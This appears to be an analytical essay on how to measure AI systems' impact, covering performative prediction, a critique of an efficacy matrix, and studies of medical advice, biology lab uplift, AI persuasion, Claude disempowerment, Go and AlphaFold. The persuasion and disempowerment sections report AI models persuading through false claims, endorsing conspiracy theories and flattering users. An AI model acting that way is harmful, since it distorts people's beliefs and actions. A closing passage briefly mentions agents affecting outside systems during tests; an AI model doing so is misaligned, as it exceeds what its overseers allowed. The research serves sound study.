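Suppose y is the traffic on a road as a share of its capacity, and a published forecast ŷ leads to traffic of R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 0 attracts so many drivers that traffic reaches 0.9, and a forecast of 0.8 deters so many that traffic is only 0.5. A forecast of 0.6 is accurate, because it leads to traffic of 0.6. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one accurate forecast exists if R is continuous (has no sudden jumps) and both the forecast and the outcome lie between 0 and 1.

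Suppose traffic would have been 0.8 without a forecast, but a forecast of 0.6 leads people to change their plans and traffic falls to 0.6. The forecast is perfectly accurate, and it has also removed a quarter of the traffic. Someone who compared only the forecast with the outcome would not see that influence.

Because predictions can change behavior, a company can make them more accurate in two ways. It can fit its predictions to what people already do, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or move people toward behavior that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

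### Performative power

How far a company can steer people is the subject of Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in a population by any action available to it:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of the firm's possible actions and U is the population, with |U| members. For each person u, z(u) is the data that describe her now, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. dist measures the difference between the two, E averages over chance, and Σ sums over everyone in the population. The supremum, "sup", gives the largest average effect across the firm's possible actions.

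For the investment adviser, z could be the amount of new money a client invests. Suppose the firm currently sends no recommendation. It could send one that 20 percent of clients would follow, or a more insistent one that 35 percent would follow. If each client who follows it invests $1,000, the average changes are $200 and $350 per client. The adviser's performative power is therefore $350 per client, or $35 million across all 100,000 clients, even if the firm never sends the insistent version.

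The earlier comparison gave the adviser a potential impact of $100 million, the amount that would move if every client followed the advice. Performative power also measures potential impact, since it uses the most effective action whether or not the firm ever takes it. It is lower here because it counts only what clients would do in response, not everything they could do, which makes it a more realistic measure of potential influence over people. But because it is an average per person, it doesn't reflect the number of clients, so an adviser with 100 equally responsive clients would also score $350.

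Scorers do not need to test every possible action, because the measured effect of any single action is a lower limit on the largest effect the agent could have. Hardt and colleagues propose using existing studies of how an item's position on a page changes what people click or watch. Scorers could test an AI assistant in a similar way by swapping the order of two products in its answers and recording which one people buy.

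In their simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and the ability to personalize decisions increases it. Two firms that compete for users can each have none if their services are perfect substitutes. This result assumes that users can escape one firm's change by switching to the other. If two assistants ran on the same model and an update changed both in the same way, switching would not help. The company that supplied the model could then have a great deal of power over users even if neither assistant had any by itself.

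### Mediation in the efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel justify the zeros in the matrix's observation-only row by saying that these agents lack direct influence, but so does every system in the mediated column. Even if the justification dropped the word "direct", the zero in that column would be hard to interpret. An agent in a mediated environment can by definition influence the outside world through people, while an observation-only agent cannot influence anything, so no system fits both descriptions and the cell should be empty.

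The simplest fix is to delete "direct" and reserve the bottom row for systems whose output reaches nobody and nothing. A camera whose recordings nobody watches would score E.0. A traffic forecaster with many users, or a monitor that shows nurses each patient's risk, would score at least E.2. Few systems would remain in the bottom row, since firms have little reason to run a system whose output nobody uses.

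Above that row, a mediated system always scores one step lower than a physical system with the same level of control. With intermediate control, the dosing system that sets the pump would get E.4 and the one whose doses the nurse always enters would get E.3. The two hospitals are the same environment by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own criteria of persistence, reversibility and consequences for others, since nobody can take back an insulin dose, whoever entered it. "Mediated" describes how the system affects patients, not the environment they are in.

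People ignore some advice, which is the most obvious justification for the reduction, but the share they ignore can be anything from none to all. A reduction of one step is too much for the nurse who always agrees and too little for the nurse who rejects every dose that differs from the chart. The reduction may also count the same resistance twice, because a system whose advice people often ignore has less control over outcomes and so already belongs in a lower row.

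A better justification for the reduction is that a person may catch dangerous errors. The nurse rejected only one dose in 1,000, but doing so prevented the system's worst effect, which matters because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want their scores to reflect risk. This supports a reduction only where the person would notice the error and has the time and authority to reject it. It also supports a lower score for harm than for ordinary effects, but the matrix does not separate the two.

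Acting through people can increase an agent's impact, because people have money, skills and legal powers that the agent lacks. A program that advises a finance minister may affect far more lives than one that controls a robotic arm. The matrix can reflect this only if the scorer gives the adviser a higher level of control, and even then the adviser cannot score above E.4.

The fixed step is easiest to defend as a default when nobody knows how people will respond. For example, taking off one step may be reasonable for a dosing system that no nurse has used yet. Once a hospital has recorded how its nurses responded to 3,000 suggestions, and what they would have done without the suggestions, it can use those records instead.

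## What studies show about effects that pass through people

To find out how much of a system's capacity gets past a person, a scorer needs three numbers: how well the system does alone, how well people do with it, and how well they do without it. Suppose a model alone diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly, people without it diagnose 50 percent, and people with it diagnose 70 percent. People have then passed on half of the model's advantage:

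share passed on = (people with the system − people without it) / (system alone − people without it)

People would have made most of those diagnoses without the model, so the 78 percent found by dividing 70 by 90 overstates the share of the model's capacity that got through. That share is below zero if the model makes people perform worse, and above one if people and the model do better together than the model does alone.

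### Medical decisions by the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides all three comparisons. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the correct course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

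The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the same scenarios and questions directly.

| Outcome | Models alone, on average | People using the models | Control group |
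| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Significantly better than people using the models |
| Chose the correct course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the model users named one, a little under half of the control group did. The share passed on was therefore negative for this outcome, even though the models did almost perfectly on their own.

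For the course of action, the share of the models' advantage that people passed along was close to zero, but this result is less certain. The models alone were only about 13 points more accurate than people. By a rough calculation, a study with groups of this size could miss a true difference of four or five points in either direction, so people may have passed along as much as a third of the advantage.

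Much of the capacity was lost before the models gave any advice. The models named a relevant condition in 91 to 99 percent of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 66 to 73 percent when talking with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

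People then lost more of the models' capacity to help when they chose among the suggestions. In at least about half of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7 percent were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than a list of everything the model had mentioned.

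The gap is not entirely the users' fault. A doctor is supposed to ask about symptoms that a patient does not think to mention, and a model that advises the public needs the same skill. The 94.9 percent fairly measures what these models could do for someone who already knew which facts mattered. For the public, about 69 percent, the average rate in the conversations, is a better estimate of how often the models could have supplied a relevant condition.

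Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did, and did poorly on different scenarios. A developer who used them to estimate uptake would have greatly overestimated it.

The models could have changed people's decisions even though accuracy was equal. If a model moves ten people in a hundred from a wrong choice to the right one, and ten others from the right choice to a wrong one, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the group chose differently. The study measured how good the decisions were, which is what matters for patients, but a model's uptake could be well above zero even when average accuracy doesn't improve. The participants were not ill, and none of them had to decide whether to call a real ambulance. Bean and colleagues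 note that the scenarios involved common conditions, so the results may differ for rare ones.

### Beginners in a laboratory

A language model cannot physically do laboratory work, so developers test it with written questions about biology. Recent models do very well on these questions, and some people infer that they could help beginners acquire skills with dangerous uses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's help improved beginners' performance in a real laboratory.

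The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

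The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

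Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of people with only the internet completed a task, then by this estimate 28 percent would complete it with language models, though the interval allows for anything from 15 to 52 percent. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent.

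Participants with models also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start more than they helped them finish. For example, people with models requested their first materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to request the right ones. Similarly, AI coding tools increase the amount of code people write by more than the number of programs they release.

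Participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use them, yet 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do better on the one task that had enough successful participants for a comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does.

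Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Asking people who haven't used a system may therefore be an unreliable way to learn about its uptake.

The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set each task separately. The trial therefore measures help with individual tasks and leaves out much of the work a whole project would require.

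### Changed opinions and money given

People limited the models' effects much more in medicine and the laboratory than in experiments on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including some of the world's best debaters.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

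| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | Additional change when AI did the persuading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. When they came back to debate again, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

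The AI's advantage depended on how fast and how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. A platform that limited message length might therefore reduce a model's influence considerably without changing the model.

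The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much opinions changed, and the number of accurate claims predicted it somewhat less well. Participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false. In the medical study, a similar difficulty in judging a model's output kept people from benefiting from much of the model's knowledge. In persuasion, this difficulty seems to have done little to protect people from being influenced, since a false claim could change an opinion about as well as a true one.

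Changing someone's opinion affects that person, but they may never act on it. A donation to charity is more clearly a mediated impact, because someone has to decide to give it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested donations separately, with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had an unrelated chat, and those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more.

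The model's impact again depends on the baseline. In 1,000 conversations like these, it would raise £147 more than the canvassers would, and £213 more than if nobody talked to those people about the charity.

Most of the effect on opinions did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later and could again give some of it away. Neither the earlier conversation with the model nor the one with the canvasser made a measurable difference. The charity would still have the money from the first donations, though, so a short-lived influence on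 a person can have a lasting result.

All of these people had agreed to take part in paid online studies and were talking to strangers by text. Outside a study, many would never have started the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long text conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Their results are good evidence about the effect of one conversation, but a political campaign would also need to know how many people would have one. The donation was also small. Someone who gives away 20 pence of a bonus might be much harder to persuade to give £200 or change her vote.

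### Potential and actualized disempowerment

Experiments can show what a model changes because the researchers decide who talks to it. Sharma and colleagues instead studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude for their own reasons during one week in December 2025. They could see what people used the model for, but usually not what happened afterward.

They were looking for disempowerment, by which they meant false beliefs, or judgements and actions that don't fit a person's own values. A conversation has disempowerment *potential* if it could lead a user to any of these, and the disempowerment is *actualized* if it does.

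Their example is a visit to the doctor, which has disempowerment potential because the doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her own health. Whether she is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers to be in her interest.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential impact because a transcript rarely shows a user's values. To protect privacy, they also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not check whether someone who asked for a resignation letter later had a new job. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations from "none" to "severe", and more than 95 percent of its ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's.

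| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Conversations with signs of actualization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 | 0.018% |

Of the 1.5 million conversations, about 720 (0.048 percent) showed signs that beliefs had actually been distorted, and about 270 (0.018 percent) showed signs that actions had been. These were roughly 10 percent of the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs and about 2 percent of those with at least moderate potential to distort actions.

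The signs came from what users wrote. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and appeared to act on them by canceling subscriptions, ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most of them kept believing the theories. Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers, describes these signs as "reasonable evidence (but not confirmation)" that people had acted on their conversations.

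Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. That is likely, but their figures could also overstate Claude's influence because the study has no comparison group. Someone who already believed that her partner was spying on her might have ended the relationship without talking to Claude. In the conversations most likely to distort beliefs, users commonly asked Claude to confirm something and then built on its answer, so many of the beliefs probably existed beforehand. Actualized disempowerment is therefore not enough to show realized impact, because it doesn't establish what Claude changed.

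Actualized disempowerment is also much narrower than mediated impact. If Claude persuades a man to see a doctor about a lump and he is glad he went, its advice has had a large effect on his life, but he has not been disempowered. The 2 percent figure for actions is therefore a poor measure of how often people act on Claude's advice. Even if Claude's advice changed what people did in a tenth of all conversations, the rate of actualized disempowerment could still be tiny.

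Disempowerment potential also differs from potential impact. Scoring Claude's potential impact would mean asking what its worst possible conversation might lead to. Sharma and colleagues counted real conversations and judged where each might lead, which is closer to measuring expected impact. Their ratings are not probabilities, but the 10 and 2 percent are a rough first estimate of how often disempowerment potential is realized. That rate was higher among users who treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it, so an average would understate the risk for them and overstate it for everyone else.

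### Where people pass the capacity on

None of the four studies measured uptake exactly, and their outcomes are too different to rank on one scale. But the studies differ in how much the person had to do before the system could have its effect.

| Setting | What the person had to do | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical scenarios | Describe the symptoms, judge the suggestions and choose | Worse than usual methods at naming conditions, and about the same at choosing what to do |
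| Laboratory tasks | Ask useful questions, spot errors and do weeks of manual work | Probably a modest benefit, with a wide interval |
| Opinions on policy | Read and reply | About 13 points at first, and 1.9 after five to ten months |
| Donations | Read, reply and choose an amount | 21.3 pence of each £1 |
| Everyday conversations with Claude | Believe the answer, or act on it | Some apparent effects, with no comparison group |

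People seem to pass on more of a system's capacity when their own part is easy. Giving money took one choice at the end of a conversation, while the laboratory tasks took weeks of work that the models could not do. A nurse who accepts a suggested insulin dose only has to enter a number, and intensive care staff rarely overruled the program that advised them. Sending a message that Claude has drafted is similarly easy.

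This explanation is plausible but far from proven. In the persuasion experiments, researchers instructed the models to change people's minds, whereas participants in the medical study decided for themselves how to use the models. The studies also used different models and different kinds of participants. A better test would keep the model and the question the same and vary only what the person has to do. For example, some patients could type in their own symptoms while others give the model their full medical notes.

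### Whether one reduction fits

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix lowers the score of any system that works through people by one step. The share of a system's capacity that takes effect through people differs too much between settings for that step to represent a typical loss. In the medical study, the share was negative for naming medical conditions and close to zero for choosing what to do. An agent that could take money directly from the participants' £1 bonuses could have taken all of it, so the persuasive model got at least a fifth of what direct access would have allowed.

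A fixed reduction works especially poorly when the share is negative, because taking one step off a score implies that the system has the same kind of effect through people as it would have alone, only smaller. The medical models were very good at naming conditions on their own, but people who used them did worse at it than people who didn't, which no reduction in the models' score would show.

The laboratory trial does not support any particular reduction either, because nobody knows how large the effect would have been without people. For persuasion, there is no direct effect to compare with, because the effect is a change in a person's mind.

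The size of the effect also varies within a single setting. The AI's influence on opinions fell by 4.2 points when it had to write like a human debater, and by 11 points over several months. A scorer who replaces the fixed step with records of how people responded should therefore say when they responded. Without such records, it would be reasonable to deduct less for a system whose users only have to click "accept" than for one whose users must carry out a difficult plan.

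### Results that may change with newer models

All four studies used models that have since been surpassed. The medical results are the oldest, since GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were in use in 2024. But better medical knowledge alone could not improve the first result in that study much, because the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on their own. To improve it, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its suggestions more clearly. It may well do both, but only another test with real people could show whether it does. The models had more room to improve at choosing the right course of action, which they got right only 56.3 percent of the time on their own.

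The laboratory result is more likely to be out of date. The mid-2025 models often gave participants incorrect technical details, and a model that made fewer such errors could help more people finish a task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. The 1.4-fold figure describes beginners using those models after four hours of training, and it may be too low for current models and more experienced users.

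The persuasion experiments used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Later models would probably be at least as persuasive if they can write as much, so the finding that AI can be more persuasive than expert humans in text is unlikely to reverse soon. How far AI's lead could grow is harder to predict, because people can read only a limited amount in 14 minutes.

About 60 percent of the Claude conversations involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is unclear whether rates of disempowerment have risen or fallen since. Anthropic reports that newer models flatter users less, and flattery was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs. But in a separate sample of user-rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the mix of users who chose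 to leave ratings had changed.

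## How the ranking of systems changes with the definition

A scorer who knows a system's capacity, its uptake and the baseline can work out its efficacy under all four definitions. Suppose a firm runs two trading systems for a day. One, an adviser, sends clients 1,000 recommendations, each for a $10,000 trade. Clients follow 30 percent of them but would have made half of those trades anyway. The other, an executing agent, is allowed to trade up to $20 million a day by itself. It makes 20 trades of $50,000 each, none of which anyone would otherwise have made.

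If clients followed every recommendation, they would trade $10 million. They actually follow 300, worth $3 million, and half of that is new.

| Definition | Adviser | Executing agent | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potential, direct only | $0 | $20 million | Executing agent |
| Potential, direct and mediated | $10 million | $20 million | Executing agent |
| Realized, direct only | $0 | $1 million | Executing agent |
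| Realized, direct and mediated | $1.5 million | $1 million | Adviser |

The executing agent's lead on the direct-only definitions is secure, since the adviser always scores zero on them. The results on the two definitions that include mediated impact could easily change. The adviser would have the higher potential impact if it sent more than 2,000 recommendations a day, or if the firm cut the executing agent's limit below $10 million. The adviser's lead on realized impact depends on the baseline, which assumes that clients would have made half of the trades anyway. If they would have made more than two thirds, the executing agent would lead on all four definitions.

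The agent could also rank higher by expected impact. Suppose it normally trades $1 million a day but occasionally uses its full $20 million, again on trades that nobody else would have made. If it does so more than once every 38 days on average, its expected impact is above $1.5 million a day.

Traded value is used here to measure impact because it is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether anyone gained or lost. If the agent's trades lose 10 percent on average and the adviser's lose 1 percent, the agent has cost people $100,000 and the adviser $15,000, so the agent has the larger effect on people's wealth. Traded value also counts $10,000 the same whether it comes from a millionaire or from someone with $20,000 in savings. And if the adviser talks 100 clients out of selling $10,000 of shares each in a panic, traded value falls by $1 million even though the adviser has made a large difference.

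### AlphaGo on the board

Go has no such number, so AlphaGo's score depends on how the scorer interprets the framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave it E.1 because it cannot change the rules of the game. But they also define control as control over outcomes, and AlphaGo controlled outcomes well enough to beat a world champion. If that counts as comprehensive control of a simulated environment, AlphaGo would score E.3.

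Their score for the Waymo car makes AlphaGo's E.1 harder to defend. They give the car E.4, which corresponds to intermediate control of a physical environment. They acknowledge that it is confined to transport but credit it with significant impact there. The car cannot change traffic law or move a road, so if being unable to change the rules made an agent "constrained", it would score only E.3. If significant impact within a narrow domain is enough for intermediate control, AlphaGo should score at least E.2.

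E.2 seems the most consistent score for what AlphaGo does on the board. An opponent places half the stones, which is a reason to stop short of E.3, though E.3 is defensible if control means winning. AlphaGo's effects are temporary, since the players clear the board after each game, but that shouldn't lower its level of control to constrained. AlphaGo already gets a low score for acting in a simulated environment, where operators can often reset everything, and lowering its level of control for the same reason would count that fact twice.

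### AlphaGo's influence on human players

None of these scores includes AlphaGo's effect on the people who studied its games. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked for such effects in more than 5.8 million decisions by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each decision, the study used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the move KataGo would have played. The quality of human decisions changed little for 66 years and then rose substantially after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

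Memorizing the programs' moves cannot fully explain the improvement. About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of openings no longer match any earlier recorded game by move 21. KataGo resembles the programs that players now train with, so its evaluations may somewhat favor those programs' style, but they are still a reasonable guide to which moves win.

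Much of this improvement probably came from AlphaGo's successors. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. On average, a player's move gave a winning probability about 3.5 percentage points lower than the best move the program Leela Zero could find. This gap barely narrowed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but it narrowed markedly, mostly in the first 50 moves, after Leela Zero's release in October 2017. Players had seen only AlphaGo's moves, but Leela Zero was open source and let them see how it rated each alternative. Players who could not learn from the programs because they were doing military service did not improve, which makes it more likely that access caused the improvement.

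The programs also made play less varied. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves in each corner in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They compared games from before and after the public release of another program, Leela, in February 2017. A corner pattern that had almost never appeared before the release became the most common one after it, reaching a share of 18.7 percent. Each year's four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13 percent before the release and as much as 37 percent after it. The study had no comparison group and relies instead on opening play having been stable for years.

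Other aspects of play were changing before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly unresolved parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, when programs weaker than AlphaGo were already improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Simply comparing games from before and after 2016 would therefore attribute to AlphaGo part of a change that began years earlier.

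Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that in 2026 professionals train daily with programs such as KataGo, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices more than 37 percent of the time. The match rate alone is weak evidence of influence, because professionals in the data going back to 1950 matched KataGo about 40 percent of the time. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, however.

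AlphaGo's realized impact depends on whether its successors are counted with it. AlphaGo alone gave players unfamiliar games to study and a reason to want such a program, but most of the measured improvement came later. Together with its successors, it changed how professional Go players train and play their openings. In both cases the influence passes through people, so a scorer who counts it should also score AlphaGo in the mediated column, where even constrained control gives E.2, the same score as ChatGPT-3.5.

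### A protein-structure predictor

AlphaFold2, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into. Biologists use the shape to work out what the protein does and how a drug might bind to it. The program has no direct impact on any cell or patient, because a scientist has to decide what to do with each prediction.

AlphaFold can predict protein structures on a far larger scale than researchers can determine them by experiment. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), researchers have worked out about 130,000 unique structures by experiment since the 1970s, and a single one can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, says in *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) that it has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and that over 3 million researchers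 in more than 190 countries have used the database. These are the developer's own figures, and the number of users does not show how many of them did anything differently.

The experiments themselves provide better evidence of uptake. Researchers can interpret their measurements faster if they start from a template, a known structure similar to the one they are looking for. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, an article from the US economic research organization NBER, looks at proteins unlike any whose structure had been solved by experiment. The probability that researchers used a template for these proteins rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold. By the end of the study period, more than half of these proteins' structures relied on a template derived from AlphaFold.

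AlphaFold's effect on what scientists produce is less clear. Hill and Stein found that the rate of new experimental structures barely changed, but that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that already had one. They found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins in the first three years, though that estimate is noisy and drug companies often do not publish such work.

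*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that AlphaFold raised the number of experimental structures by 41 percent for proteins that it predicts confidently along their whole length. Follow-up structures of proteins that researchers had already studied rose by 64 percent, while first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase.

This result and Hill and Stein's unchanged rate could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with proteins that it predicts badly, whereas the unchanged rate is for all proteins together. Suppose laboratories solve 100 structures a year in each of two groups of proteins, then solve ten fewer in one group and ten more in the other. The counts become 90 and 110, a relative increase of 22 percent, while the total stays at 200. Hill and Stein's 15 to 40 percent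 is also a relative increase, so part of it may be research that would otherwise have gone to other proteins. Redirecting research is still an impact, but a scorer who counted only the total number of structures would miss it.

Hassabis and colleagues cite a more favorable estimate, that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40 percent more novel experimental structures. The estimate comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, which published a summary of its work by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*. The lab acknowledges support from Google DeepMind but says it kept full control of the analysis. It measured associations, so the 40 percent may partly reflect that productive laboratories adopted the program sooner. The studies also disagree about how AlphaFold affects which proteins researchers study. Hassabis and colleagues say that users' structures are more likely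 to differ from known ones, while Mohnen and Gans find that AlphaFold led researchers to experiment on structurally novel proteins less often.

### Eight systems on four definitions

The table below uses a rough common scale to compare systems as different as AlphaGo and AlphaFold. "Low" means the effects are minor or reach few people. "Medium" means they are substantial but mostly confined to one institution, profession or region, and "high" means they are substantial for the public at large. Each score covers a whole system across all its users, with its present tools and permissions. The scores exclude direct effects on readers' feelings, such as distress at a cruel reply.

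The published scores don't account for reach, so the table treats ChatGPT-3.5 as a trial with 1,000 users and adds a similar assistant with 100 million users. The real ChatGPT had a very large audience, so its actual impact is closer to that of the second assistant. The table also adds AlphaFold2, a hospital monitor that only raises alarms, and a highly capable model with broad access to tools but only 50 permitted users.

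J marks a judgement. The other placings follow from the definitions or from the studies of Go and AlphaFold.

| System | Potential, direct only | Potential, direct and mediated | Realized, direct only | Realized, direct and mediated | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | Low | Medium (J) | Low | Low (J), or medium with its successors | It acts only on a board, but professionals learned from its games and more from later programs |
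| ChatGPT-3.5, 1,000 users | None | Low (J) | None | Low (J) | It cannot act without a person, and few people use it |
| Chat assistant without tools, 100 million users | None | High (J) | None | High (J) | It cannot act either, but a small share of its answers could change very many decisions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Medium (J) | High (J) | Low (J) | Medium (J) | It can send commands to other software but acts mainly through people |
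| Waymo car | High (J) | High (J) | Medium (J) | Medium (J) | It could injure people with no human decision in between, but many passengers would have traveled anyway |
| AlphaFold2 | None | High (J) | None | Medium | It could help lead to new drugs, but the measured effects so far are in basic research |
| Hospital alarm monitor | None | Medium (J) | None | Low (J) | Staff have to respond, and they would have noticed some of the problems anyway |
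| Capable model, 50 users | High (J) | High (J) | Low (J) | Low (J) | It could do a great deal, but few people have used it |

The large assistant's user base is an assumption, but there is good evidence that people use assistants heavily. For example, Sharma and colleagues took 1.5 million conversations from a single week. If each user asks one question a day, and one answer in 1,000 leads someone to make a different decision, the trial version would change one decision a day and the large assistant 100,000. Most of those decisions may be trivial, such as what to cook, so rating the large assistant "high" depends on the rest being important enough.

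The Waymo car's realized impact depends strongly on the baseline. If a passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi, the car changes the risk of a crash, the fare, and whether a driver gets paid, but it barely affects where she ends up. If the baseline is no transport at all, each trip counts in full as the car's impact.

An alarm monitor can have an impact even when it is silent. Suppose nurses check patients less often once the monitor is running. If the monitor then misses a patient's decline, the nurses may notice the decline later than they would have without the monitor. A count of alarms would not include this harm. The monitor would also have a direct impact if the hospital connected it to an infusion pump so that an alarm stopped the drug automatically.

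The restricted model's "low" rating is the least certain in the table, because its 50 users could be influential. If they run a country's central bank or a large AI company, a few answers could have more effect than millions of recipes. The model may also affect outside systems during tests, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did. A scorer who knew only the number of users could not rule out a much higher score.

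### Which choice moves which system

The Waymo car is the only system that scores at least medium on every definition. It drives itself, people already use it, and it could cause serious accidents. The choice between direct and mediated impact makes little difference to its score, because most of its impact is direct.

The large assistant's rank changes the most. It scores zero under both definitions that count only direct impact, but ranks first, with no ties, on realized impact when mediated effects count. AlphaFold2's rank changes almost as much, for the same reason. The assistant's reach places it above the trial of ChatGPT-3.5 only if mediated impact counts.

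The restricted model shares the top score on potential impact but scores low on realized impact, whether or not effects through people count. Giving it to more users could quickly raise its realized impact.

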